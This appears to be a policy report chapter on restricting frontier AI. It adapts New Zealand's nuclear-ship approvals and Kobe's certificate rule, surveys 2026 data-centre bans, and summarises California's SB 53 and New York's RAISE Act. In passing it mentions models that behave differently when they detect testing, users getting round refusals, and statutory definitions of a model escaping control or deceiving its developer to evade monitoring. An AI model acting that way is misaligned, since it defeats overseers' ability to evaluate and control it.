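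A government that wants to send a ship must give six weeks' notice, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Guidelines for the Diplomatic and Consular Corps* (2026). Ministry officials assess the ship and write a recommendation, which goes to the foreign minister and then the Prime Minister. Since the Act began, officials have never asked whether a ship has nuclear weapons or a reactor. Instead they look up the type of ship, its weapons and its engines, and consider these with the country's nuclear policy and the purpose of the visit.

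Some cases are easy to decide, such as Canada's 2021 request to send the frigate HMCS *Calgary*. Officials pointed out that Canada has no nuclear weapons or any relevant means of delivering them.

Officials had to consider India's patrol vessel *Sumitra* more carefully in 2016. India has nuclear weapons, is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and had fired the Dhanush, a ship-launched missile that can carry a nuclear warhead, from patrol vessels. Officials noted that the Dhanush needs a conspicuous platform on the flight deck and that India had adapted only two ships for it, both of another class. They concluded that the *Sumitra* would not have the missile aboard. The ship ran on diesel, and its visible guns were a 76-millimeter gun and two 30-millimeter guns.

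Chinese visits involved more secrecy. When a Chinese military transport plane came to an exercise in 2018, the ministry reasoned that China normally keeps its warheads in central storage, that its air force's nuclear bombs are for bombers, and that this aircraft was unarmed. However, it released several papers on Chinese ships with passages withheld on national security grounds. People outside the government can check the ships' engines and guns, but have to take part of the reasoning about China on trust.

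### The *Sampson* clearance

In 2016 New Zealand invited foreign navies to its navy's anniversary celebrations, and the United States proposed sending the destroyer USS *Sampson* to Auckland from November 17 to 23. No American naval vessel had visited since the Act became law. The US ambassador had already said that the neither-confirm-nor-deny policy would stay in place, so officials had to build their case without any US statement about the *Sampson* itself.

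They began with the US Navy's website and *Jane's Fighting Ships*, a standard reference book. The *Sampson* was one of 62 destroyers of the Arleigh Burke class and was powered by four gas turbines, so section 11 did not bar it. The evidence about its weapons was less conclusive. The ship carried conventional Tomahawk cruise missiles, but the navy had also had a nuclear version.

Officials therefore turned to American policy. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush ordered tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships, attack submarines and naval aircraft. On July 2, 1992, he announced that their removal was complete. The US later decided to retire the nuclear Tomahawk, which it had kept available for attack submarines. The ministry inferred the missile's retirement partly from a navy instruction that mentioned it in the 2010 version but not in the 2013 version.

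The ministry then looked for confirmation from outside the US government. It cited a 2012 report by the Federation of American Scientists, the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. These sources agreed, but they were not fully independent of one another, because the researcher Hans Kristensen contributed to all three. Finally, officials consulted the defense force, the defense ministry and the government's intelligence assessors, none of which had secret information that contradicted the public record.

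They concluded that no American surface ship carried nuclear weapons, so the *Sampson* did not either. They recommended an approval covering the visit and the five days before and after it.

The reasoning is good, but it depended on a decision in which New Zealand had no part. At the end of the Cold War, the United States removed nuclear weapons from its surface ships and said so publicly. Without that 1991–92 withdrawal, officials would have had only the ship's type and the navy's silence to go on, much as they did with the *Buchanan*. The evidence they used for the *Sampson* had been available for most of the 24 years before its visit, so the obstacle to visits by American surface ships during that time was political.

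General assurances about nuclear weapons had also failed before. Japan bars nuclear weapons from its territory, and its governments denied for decades that the United States was bringing them in. Nautilus Institute's *Japan Under the US Nuclear Umbrella* (2015) found frequent references in declassified American documents to nuclear weapons operations on Japanese soil and in Japanese harbors. The evidence for the 1991 withdrawal is better, because a president announced it and researchers have since been able to compare it with declassified records. But the withdrawal covered only some kinds of ship. Federation of American Scientists' *Declassified* reports that the ballistic missile submarine USS *Louisiana* visited Crete in December 1999 with 24 missiles and an estimated 192 warheads aboard. A later president could also put weapons back on surface ships, and New Zealand's officials would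 then have to start again.

### Kobe asks for a certificate

The Japanese port of Kobe took the opposite approach and required every visiting warship to provide a certificate that it had no nuclear weapons aboard. In 1974 Gene La Rocque, a retired American admiral, told Congress that US warships took nuclear weapons into foreign ports, including Japanese ones. On March 18, 1975, Kobe's municipal assembly voted unanimously to refuse entry to ships carrying nuclear weapons, and port officials devised the certificate requirement.

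Kobe's power comes from managing the port, not from the resolution, which is not a statute. Kobe City's *経済港湾委員会記録* (2025), the minutes of an assembly committee that oversees the port, describe the rules. Ships need the city's permission to use its berths. A city ordinance forbids the mayor to permit uses likely to disturb public order, and lets the mayor demand documents from users. But Japan's Port and Harbor Act forbids port managers to treat anyone unequally.

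Kobe has long regarded the certificate as compatible with that duty because the requirement applied equally to every navy. Osaka City, which has its own resolution on the peaceful use of its port, cites the same provision as a reason to admit foreign ships unless they would interfere with running the port.

In 1998 the Canadian supply ship HMCS *Protecteur* arrived in Kobe without a certificate, after the Japanese government had vouched that it carried no nuclear weapons. Kobe let it into the port but never assigned it a berth, and it ended up at a nearby Japanese naval base. The city could refuse the use of its own wharves but had no control over the base.

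The certificate in effect banned American warships. Japan Press Weekly's *US applies for its warship to be permitted to call at Kobe* (2025), from a publisher linked to the Japanese Communist Party, counts 432 visits by US warships between 1960 and 1974 and none in the next fifty years. French, Indian and Italian ships complied, according to The Japan Times (2014). So did a Chilean navy sailing ship, which was very unlikely to have carried a warhead. The United States refused on the grounds that certifying one ship would breach its policy on all of them. The Japan Times' *Kobe declaration a thorn in the side of diplomacy* (2001) reported that the dispute was still unresolved after a quarter of a century. After the Kobe earthquake of January 1995, the city declined most offers of help from the US Navy, partly because of the rule.

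American ships could go elsewhere. In August 2001 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* docked for four days at Himeji, another port in the same prefecture. The Japan Times' *U.S. cruiser makes rare Himeji visit* (2001) reported that it was the first US military ship at any port in the prefecture since 1975. The navy would not discuss the ship's weapons there either, but Himeji did not require a certificate for entry.

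### How an American ship got into Kobe

The USS *Warrior* ended the fifty-year record on March 24, 2025, when it entered Kobe without a certificate. It is a mine countermeasures ship about 68 meters long with a crew of just over 90, according to the U.S. Navy's *USS Warrior Visits Kobe* (2025). Kobe City's minutes show how the port came to admit it.

The local harbor master, a national official, told the city about the visit on February 18. On March 7 Kobe wrote to Japan's foreign ministry. The ministry replied on March 13, citing American announcements from 1991, 1994 and 2010 on removing nuclear weapons from ships, and said the *Warrior* had no capacity to carry them. On March 14 the US consul general told the port director, Hasegawa, in a meeting that American policy was not to carry nuclear weapons on surface ships, but would not discuss any individual ship. The city gave permission on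 March 21.

Assembly members questioned Hasegawa on the morning the *Warrior* docked. One of them, Awahara, had learned about the visit on March 18, the fiftieth anniversary of the resolution. Hasegawa said he had asked the consulate for a certificate, but he could not give the date of the request and had no record of it. The record of the March 14 meeting does not mention a certificate. Hasegawa told the committee that Kobe would keep asking for certificates. When members asked whether the city would refuse ships that did not provide one, he said the final decision was the mayor's.

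On the evidence, Kobe's decision to admit the *Warrior* was as sound as New Zealand's on the *Sampson*. Both relied on public American policy and the type of ship, and a small minesweeper was an even safer case than a destroyer. But the decision weakened Kobe's rule. Kobe had told every navy that only a certificate would do, and in 1998 it had not given the *Protecteur* a berth without one, yet it gave the *Warrior* a berth on other evidence. Awahara argued that this was the unequal treatment the Port and Harbor Act forbids, since Chile had had to certify a sailing ship. New Zealand avoided this problem because its Act does not require any particular kind of evidence.

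Other Japanese ports have gone further toward treating the question as a formality. Tomakomai City, on the northern island of Hokkaido, describes its procedure as an adaptation of Kobe's. Instead of requiring a certificate, it sends written questions to the foreign ministry and the US consulate, and it accepts a notice from the national government as sufficient assurance of safety. Hakodate, also on Hokkaido, received notice on August 18, 2026 that the *Warrior* was coming. It made similar inquiries and decided a week later that there was no obstacle to the visit, according to Hakodate City's *米国海軍艦船「ウォーリア」の函館港入港について* (2026). If a port will accept the ministry's standard answer every time, its procedure no longer restricts visits.

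### The same rule for an AI model

A country could adapt section 9 to AI by forbidding companies to offer a frontier model there without a minister's approval. The minister could approve a model only if satisfied that it would not do certain things, such as give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. The government could therefore keep a model out without proving that it was dangerous.

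Most of the evidence could come from public sources. Leading developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what risks they found. Government institutes and independent groups run their own evaluations. Researchers also estimate how much computing went into training a model, even when the developer does not disclose it. A counterpart to section 11 could bar any model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing, such as California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, regardless of the other evidence.

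The *Sampson* file carries over to AI like this:

| What officials checked | Evidence on the *Sampson* | Counterpart for an AI model | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Navy website, *Jane's Fighting Ships* | Model version, and whether its weights are public | The version can change after approval |
| Propulsion | Four gas turbines | Computing used in training | Developers may not publish it, and estimates are rough |
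| Official policy | 1991 order and 1992 announcement | System card and company safety policy | The developer is describing its own product |
| Outside experts | Three publications on nuclear forces | Independent evaluations | Testers may miss abilities |
| Secret information | Intelligence assessors | A government testing body | Few small states have one |

Such a file would be worth having, and a small country could compile one without training any models itself. But it would support a much weaker conclusion than the *Sampson* file, for reasons beyond the quality of the documents.

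### Software does not wait outside the harbor

A warship stays out of port until the Prime Minister approves its visit, but people in the country may already be using an AI model over the internet without approval while a minister is still reading its system card.

To make refusal the default again, the government would have to attach the rule to something a developer or its customers cannot do unnoticed, such as supplying a public agency, selling to a licensed bank or renting computers in a local data center. Private use of models hosted abroad would mostly continue. New Zealand accepts a similar gap for ships passing through its territorial sea, but those ships do little for people on shore, whereas someone using a foreign model gets nearly everything it can offer.

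### A model can change after approval

The *Sampson*'s approval covered one ship for a short period, during which nobody could put a nuclear warhead aboard in Auckland without a serious risk of discovery. A developer can update an AI model on its own computers overnight, and can connect it to new tools or loosen its safeguards without retraining it. Approval of a model would therefore have to apply to a specific version and expire, and the developer would have to report significant changes. Even these conditions would not be enough for an open-weight model, because anyone with a copy can retrain it.

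The number of decisions matters as well as their difficulty. Suppose officials are 95 percent sure of each approval and their mistakes are independent. With six approvals a year, the chance of at least one mistake is about 26 percent. If five developers each released a new version every two months, officials would make 30 approvals a year, and the chance would rise to about 79 percent. In reality the errors would probably be linked, as with American warships, where one false policy statement would undermine every approval.

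Section 10 of New Zealand's Act lets the Prime Minister approve a whole class of foreign military aircraft for a set period, including those that support Antarctic research, so some routine cases don't need separate decisions. An AI regulator could similarly approve small or old models as a class and spend its time on new ones.

### A model has no hull

Officials could tell that the *Sumitra* was not carrying the Dhanush missile because a ship that carries it has an obvious launch platform. A chat window looks the same whether or not the model behind it can design a pathogen, so testers have to find out what a model can do by trying to get it to do it. If the model gives dangerous help, they know it has the ability. If it does not, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to ask. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

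The US Navy knew whether the *Buchanan* was nuclear-armed but would not say. AI developers disclose much more about their models, but they may not know everything the models can do. A developer can write an honest system card that is wrong about what users will get out of the model six months later.

AI also has no equivalent of the 1991 withdrawal, which let New Zealand's officials draw conclusions about one ship from what they knew about the entire surface fleet. Developers commonly train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but this can leave the underlying knowledge in place, and users keep finding ways around the refusals. A government can learn the most from a model's type when it is a small, older model, but it would have the least reason to ban those models.

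A minister who read "satisfied" strictly would therefore refuse almost every frontier model, and one who read it loosely would approve almost all of them. Judging by the *Buchanan* case, the choice would depend largely on what the minister thought voters would tolerate. A legislature that wanted a more consistent rule would have to define the required evidence itself. It could, for example, require that an evaluator the developer does not control has tested the exact version on offer within the previous six months.

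This would be closer to Kobe's approach than to New Zealand's, since evaluators usually need the developer's cooperation to test a model thoroughly. That may be an advantage for AI, because a company with local customers and bank accounts can be fined for a false statement or lose its contracts. A foreign warship has immunity, so the US Navy would have faced little more than embarrassment over a false certificate. AI developers also don't share the Navy's policy of neither confirming nor denying, so a government has less reason to avoid asking them what their models can do.

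But a developer that expects little revenue from a small country may decide that a certificate is not worth the trouble. The US Navy made the same decision about Kobe for fifty years, and no American warship docked there in that time. If an AI company made that decision about a country, people there would probably still have its model on their phones.

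## Banning data centres

A council that cannot keep an AI model off its residents' phones can still refuse to host a data centre, as American towns often did in 2026. Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands had tried this earlier, and their experience better shows what happens to the projects afterwards.

### Ways to refuse a building

Councils usually restrict data centres through zoning. A zoning code divides land into districts and lists what owners may build in each, so a council can keep data centres out of every district or confine them to heavy industrial land. A council can also impose a moratorium, in which it temporarily stops processing applications while its staff write permanent rules. New Orleans took a similar approach with an interim zoning district, which the City Council says restricts certain kinds of development while planners study them.

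These rules seldom affect existing facilities. *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026), from the City of Mattoon, Illinois, tells residents that existing businesses can keep operating. A developer that already has its approvals usually has vested rights, meaning it can finish its project under the old rules. An ordinance drafted for the City of Savannah, Georgia, protects such rights, lists grounds for exceptions and expires automatically.

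Refusing a data centre a grid connection or a water permit may change its design without stopping it. Without a grid connection, a rich developer may generate its own electricity, usually from gas. Without a permit for evaporative cooling, the developer may be able to use another cooling system that needs much less water and somewhat more power.

In some places, voters can directly restrict public funding for data centres instead of their construction. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66 percent voted to require voter approval before the city creates large districts whose future property taxes help pay for development, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026).

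### Monterey Park's permanent ban

Monterey Park, a city of about 62,000 near Los Angeles, passed what was probably the first permanent data centre ban by popular vote in the United States. Legal Planet's *One Big Loser in the California Primary is Already Clear* (2026) traces the campaign to 2024, when a developer proposed a site about 500 feet from homes. The developer planned a 218,400-square-foot building that would draw about 50 megawatts and bring the city about $5 million a year in tax.

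On June 2, 2026, voters in a California city decided whether to "prohibit data centers citywide" to protect air quality, drinking water and public health, and to "prevent impacts to electricity and water rates". The final count was 10,321 to 1,362, or 88 percent in favour, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

Monterey Park's ban covers data centres on one acre or more, whether they serve users on the site or elsewhere. Ballotpedia's *Monterey Park, California, Measure NDC, Prohibit Data Centers Measure (June 2026)* notes an exemption for smaller facilities that are incidental to another business, such as a hospital's own server room. Only another citywide vote can repeal the ban.

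The developer had withdrawn in April, when a city moratorium was already in place, according to Bisnow's *SoCal City Decisively Passes First-In-Nation Data Center Ban*. The vote therefore stopped no active project, though the prospect of it may have helped drive the developer away. The ban now saves residents from fighting the next proposal.

### Pauses in Oklahoma City and Tulsa

Temporary rules are easier to pass and to loosen. On April 21, 2026, Oklahoma City's council voted unanimously to stop taking and processing applications to build or expand data centres until the end of the year. Its stated reason was the need to study the effects of data centres on energy, water and land (City of Oklahoma City, *Oklahoma City Council approves moratorium on new data centers*, 2026). The council exempted two rezoning cases already under way.

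Four weeks later, Oklahoma City's council voted 7–2 to exempt two more sites and any data centre using less than 75 megawatts from its pause on development, according to KGOU's *After pausing data center development, OKC city council adds exemptions* (2026). Councilwoman JoBeth Hamon said that naming particular properties felt like favouritism. Officials wanted businesses with modest data centres to be able to expand, according to Oklahoma City Free Press' *City Council’s data center exemptions raise questions of favoritism*.

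In late October the Oklahoma City council approved zoning for a large data centre complex on the city's western edge (Fieldcamp, 2026, *City Council approves zoning for massive data center in west OKC*). Two weeks later it extended its data centre moratorium through December 2027. It had just approved a rezoning for Beltline Energy, which had applied before the moratorium began (KTOK, 2026, *OKC Extends Data Center Moratorium Through 2027*). The moratorium has therefore held back new applicants while letting some of the largest known plans through.

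Focal News' *Piedmont Council Approves Data Center Rezonings Over Residents' Objections* (2026) reports that by early December the nearby city of Piedmont had rezoned land for two data centres, one of them Beltline's. Beltline's project can't simply be a case of displacement, in which a refused project moves elsewhere, because the company had also won its case in Oklahoma City.

On March 25, Tulsa's council voted to pause data centre construction after residents objected to Project Anthem, a $1 billion data centre on 340 acres that turned out to be Meta's. Councillor Laura Bellis had asked for a year but settled for nine months, according to Tulsa Flyer (2026). Morgan reported in *Tulsa City Council votes to approve moratorium on data center construction* that the pause exempted the first two phases of Project Anthem, the only major project in the county's pipeline.

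City planners have since proposed confining data centres over 100,000 square feet to heavier industrial zones and keeping them 1,500 feet from homes and other protected uses, up from 250. Councillors expect to finish the new rules by March 31, 2027 (Tomlinson, 2026, *Tulsa data center moratorium likely to be extended through 2027*).

### Where the line falls

Most of these rules exempt small data centres, so whether they affect advanced AI depends on the threshold. Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* sets it at 20 megavolt-amperes (a unit of electrical capacity close to the megawatt), while other rules base it on the size of the building.

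| Place | Rule | Smallest data centre covered |
|---|---|---|
| Monterey Park, California | Permanent ban | One acre of land |
| Mattoon, Illinois | Moratorium | Just over 21,780 square feet |
| Savannah, Georgia | Draft moratorium | 10 megawatts |
| Seattle, Washington | Temporary freeze | Just over 20 megavolt-amperes |
| Oklahoma City | Moratorium through 2027 | 75 megawatts |

Floor area is a poor measure of a data centre's capacity for AI because, as Tulsa Flyer points out, a small building packed with AI servers can use more energy than a warehouse ten times its size. A power threshold avoids that problem but can still allow a lot of computing. By the same rough arithmetic as for Datagrid's Southland site, a data centre just under Oklahoma City's power threshold could pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about six and a half weeks.

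### Pauses by whole states

State-level action is harder to count. In April *Trump's AI National Policy Framework*, an article from the activist news outlet Unicorn Riot, cited a tracker showing that at least 11 states, including New York, had temporarily banned or restricted AI data centres. But New York's lawmakers were still moving toward a one-year ban in June, according to Legal Planet, so the tracker's total must include measures weaker than statewide bans. The Unicorn Riot article also says that such limits, along with supply shortages, delayed or cancelled nearly half of the AI data centres planned for 2026, but it doesn't separate the effect of the bans from that of the shortages.

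Statewide votes are rare too. By August, Ballotpedia (2026) had identified only two proposed statewide measures on data centres. One would ban data centres in Ohio that exceed a set level of electricity demand.

### The votes of November 3, 2026

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres that day and went against the industry on 40, according to a tally for the election website Ballotpedia (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Ohio had 21 of the measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). A consulting firm counted 45 measures, also with a single win for the industry.

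| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved full bans | 5 |
| Approved partial bans, mostly on large data centres or with narrow exceptions | 12 |
| Approved six-month moratoriums | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, voter-approval rules or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved advisory statements against data centres | 2 |
| Rejected advisory statements in favour | 7 |
| Rejected rezonings and other steps toward particular projects | 6 |
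| Rejected a review requirement for large projects | 1 |

Nine of the 40 defeats for the industry were only advisory. Of the other 31, five were outright bans, and several each concerned a single piece of land, including four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio. Some of the rest do not prohibit anything. In Grove City, Ohio, for example, voters must now approve projects that use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day, so a popular project could still win approval.

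The industry's win came in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people where Applied Digital is building a large data centre for Oracle. Residents had proposed requiring independent reviews, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved big industrial projects, but voters rejected the measure by 325 to 105. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, points out that it would not have affected the Applied Digital site. The mayor called the measure a burden on a small city and said it covered other businesses too.

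Supporters of the measure blamed a campaign against it (Minot Daily News, *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*, 2026). They also had reason to feel shut out, since residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction began, and the mayor had signed a nondisclosure agreement with the developer two months earlier (Rogelberg, *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, 2026).

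The industry won again on December 1, when voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, let the city issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre already under construction (Platt 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). By mid-November the industry had lost on 46 of 47 measures (McCauley 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*), so Clarksville's two measures bring the total to 46 losses out of 49. Hollis, Maine, votes on a 180-day pause on December 8, and Mandan, North Dakota, votes a week later on a ban on data centres of 25 megawatts or more.

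### Singapore, Dublin and the Netherlands

Most of the American rules are too new to have a visible effect on where companies build, but Singapore's restrictions are old enough to have had one. In 2019 the government stopped releasing state land for data centres and stopped allowing new ones on land it had already released. Data centres used about 7 percent of the country's electricity in 2020, and the island has little room for solar or wind power.

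The pause ended in 2022, and the government began rationing new capacity. Companies competed for it by showing how efficiently they would use power, and in July 2023 the government divided about 80 megawatts among four winning bids. In 2024 it said it would make room for at least 300 megawatts more.

Meanwhile, developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. The research firm DC Byte put Johor's data centre capacity at about 10 megawatts in 2021 and more than 1,300 megawatts in 2024, although most of the 2024 figure was planned or under construction. This is the clearest case of displacement on record, and the timing suggests it took about two years to begin.

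But some of Johor's data centres would have gone there anyway. The Malaysian total is far more than Singapore would plausibly have approved in those years, and Johor had cheap land and power just as demand for AI took off. Johor has since also become more selective, and in 2024 a new state committee rejected nearly a third of the first proposals it considered.

Ireland restricted data centres by limiting their access to the electricity grid. In November 2021 its energy regulator told the network operators to consider each data centre's location and its ability to supply its own power when deciding on grid connections. This effectively halted new connections in the Dublin area, and the grid operator expected the halt to last until 2028. In December 2025 the regulator replaced the 2021 rules with a policy that requires large new data centres to provide generation or storage to match their demand.

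Despite the halt, Irish data centres' share of national electricity use rose from 14 percent in 2021 to 22 percent in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office. Sites with existing contracts kept expanding towards the capacity they had been promised. When South Dublin's county council went further and banned data centres in its 2022 development plan, a national minister ordered it to remove the ban. Some developers turned to gas to generate their own power, and others looked outside Dublin, but the evidence on where the projects went is much thinner than for Singapore.

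The Dutch government restricted only the largest data centres. In February 2022 it suspended new sites of more than 10 hectares and 70 megawatts for nine months, and it later made the restriction permanent, except in two northern municipalities that already hosted such sites. The best-known plan, Meta's 166-hectare campus at Zeewolde, collapsed that year after opposition in parliament and a local election won by a party that opposed it. Meta announced a data centre in Talavera de la Reina, Spain, in the same month it suspended the Dutch plan. The timing suggests that Meta may have moved the project, but a company that size plans several sites at once.

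### What a refusal subtracts

The lasting cut in capacity from a refusal equals the blocked capacity times the share that nobody rebuilds elsewhere. The delay to the rebuilt part counts too, but it is a length of time, so the two can be added only in megawatt-years, where one megawatt-year is one megawatt available for a year. If a town blocks C megawatts, companies rebuild a share d elsewhere, and that part opens t years late, the loss over T years is

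C × (1 − d) × T + C × d × t

Take a 100-megawatt project and a period of five years. The last column compares the loss with Amazon's 1,037-megawatt site near New Carlisle.

| Share rebuilt | Delay | Lasting cut | Loss over five years | Same as closing the New Carlisle site for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 MW | 500 MW-years | 176 days |
| 50% | 1 year | 50 MW | 300 MW-years | 106 days |
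| 90% | 1 year | 10 MW | 140 MW-years | 49 days |
| 100% | 1 year | 0 MW | 100 MW-years | 35 days |
| 100% | 2 years | 0 MW | 200 MW-years | 70 days |

Singapore's experience is closest to the last row. If that is typical, a town's ban mostly delays AI development, and the amount delayed is small compared with one very large site.

Even these figures could be too high. A developer that is short of chips rather than sites would install the same chips somewhere else and lose little. A site that opens a year late may hold newer chips, which do more work per megawatt and make up part of the loss. A developer that already has spare room at another site may not be delayed at all.

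The share rebuilt, d, also depends on how many other places refuse. One town's refusal leaves a developer thousands of alternatives, but if most places with a strong grid connection refused, d would fall and each refusal would prevent more capacity from being built. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* argues that ballot limits could substantially affect AI capacity, because the largest proposed sites are for AI. That would require refusals to spread well beyond the places that voted in 2026, including to the remote sites with cheap power that developers prefer.

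### Bills, water and noise

Few of these bans have much to do with the dangers of advanced AI. Monterey Park's ballot question did not mention AI. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, traces the November results to anger over utility costs and pollution, and Trapnell adds water, land and the noise of cooling systems and generators. Some campaigners do connect data centres with the dangers of AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *AI Regulation* that limits on data centres should be combined with rules on what AI may do.

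A refusal blocks the same number of megawatts whatever the reason, but the reason affects what developers can do next. Moving the data centre thirty miles away satisfies people who object to its noise, but gives only a delay to people who fear the models it will train. A company can also answer complaints about bills and water by paying for its own power plant or changing its cooling system, and then build as much computing capacity as it originally planned.

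Legal Planet cites a poll in which at least seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre near their home, up from an even split the previous autumn. The poll shows strong support for local refusals, but it is little evidence of whether people want fewer data centres overall. In court, however, a local motive is an advantage, as it was for Cambridge's rule on chemical agents.

### Jobs and tax revenue

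Developers argue that a town that refuses a data centre loses investment, construction work and tax revenue, and that residents overstate the noise and the effect on electricity rates. Applied Digital's Nick Phillips told Rogelberg that the company chose Harwood partly because it could create jobs and economic benefits there. Unions sometimes share the economic concerns. When Lansing, Michigan, passed a 182-day pause in July 2026, a local union representative warned that it could hurt the city's economy, according to Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026). Some residents also worried that developers would go to other cities.

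The argument about tax is stronger than the one about jobs. Building a data centre employs many people for a year or two, but running one takes few, and speakers in Tulsa gave this as a reason for the pause. The tax can be substantial, and Monterey Park gave up about $5 million a year, or roughly $80 per resident. But how much a town collects depends on the deal. Clarksville's bonds come with an agreement for payments in lieu of taxes, so the city will receive a negotiated sum instead of the ordinary property tax.

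Developers can afford to raise their offers. On Monterey Park's figures, a 100-megawatt data centre would bring in about $10 million a year, which is little for a company spending $1 billion on a single site, as Meta is in Tulsa. OpenAI and others have been promising more local benefits since the November votes, according to Rogelberg. A council that refused a data centre over electricity bills may well accept a better offer and let the developer build on the original site.

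## State laws on AI developers

Refusing a data centre affects only one site, but regulating the developer can affect every model the company makes, including those it trains elsewhere, as long as the company cannot realistically ignore the state's courts. American states do not need permission from Congress to try this, because they have a general power to protect public health and safety.

A state has more influence over AI developers that have their head offices or many customers there. Its attorney general can subpoena documents from a company based in the state, and a judge can punish the company for disobeying an order. A state without head offices can still set conditions for selling to its residents, and these matter more to developers if the state has more residents. California has several of the leading developers and more than one in nine Americans. New York has about one in seventeen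 Americans, but none of the leading developers is based there.

Cities have much less room than states to regulate AI developers. California's SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically concerns how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, can therefore regulate the companies' offices but not how they manage catastrophic risk from their models.

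### What SB 53 requires

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any used in later retraining. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

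A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" on its website, describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The developer must explain how it decides whether a model's abilities are dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The framework must also cover models that only the developer's own staff use. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

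Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

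With each new or substantially modified model, developers must publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. Companies can meet these requirements with the system cards they already write. Every three months, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

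Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident involve harm that has already happened, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The fourth occurs when a model, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

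The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report them. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators would amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The current text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk as California's law and requires nearly the same frameworks and reports.

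New York gives developers less time than California to report most incidents. They have 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe an incident has occurred. Both states require a report within 24 hours if there is imminent danger. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Unlike California, New York has no special protection for whistleblowers at AI companies.

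A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's main owners, its offices and three contacts. The company must also pay a share of the oversight office's running costs. The Act gives the office no power to reject a filing because a model is dangerous, so the requirement is not a safety licence. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for failing to file.

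The oversight office is part of the Department of Financial Services and can write further rules. Hochul has said that the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The Act expressly mentions additional reporting and publication requirements, so a developer could fairly argue that a mandatory kill switch needs a new statute.

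### Developers write their own limits

Neither state forbids a training run or requires a licence to train or release a model. A developer may build a model of any size and release it with known dangers, as long as it follows its own framework and does not mislead the public about those dangers.

That last condition is the most demanding part of both laws, because a state can penalise a company for breaking its own promises. But the company decides what to promise, and a developer that worries about lawsuits has an incentive to write vaguely. A company can also loosen its framework before releasing a risky model and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. Journalists and customers can read the framework, so a company that visibly weakens it may damage its reputation, even though it would not be fined.

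The fines are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026 averages about $1 million every three minutes.

### What SB 1047 would have added

California legislators had passed a much stronger bill in 2024, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or comparable harm.

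New York's Act was originally closer to SB 1047 than to the law California eventually passed. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley, describes what the amendments removed.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE as first signed | SB 53 | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
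| Yearly independent audit | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Time to report most incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 10% of the cost of training computation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | 30% of that cost | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |

SB 1047's maximum penalties would have risen with the cost of a model's computation. For a first violation, the maximum would have been $10 million for the cheapest model the bill covered and $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion in computation. The largest penalties would have applied only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat.

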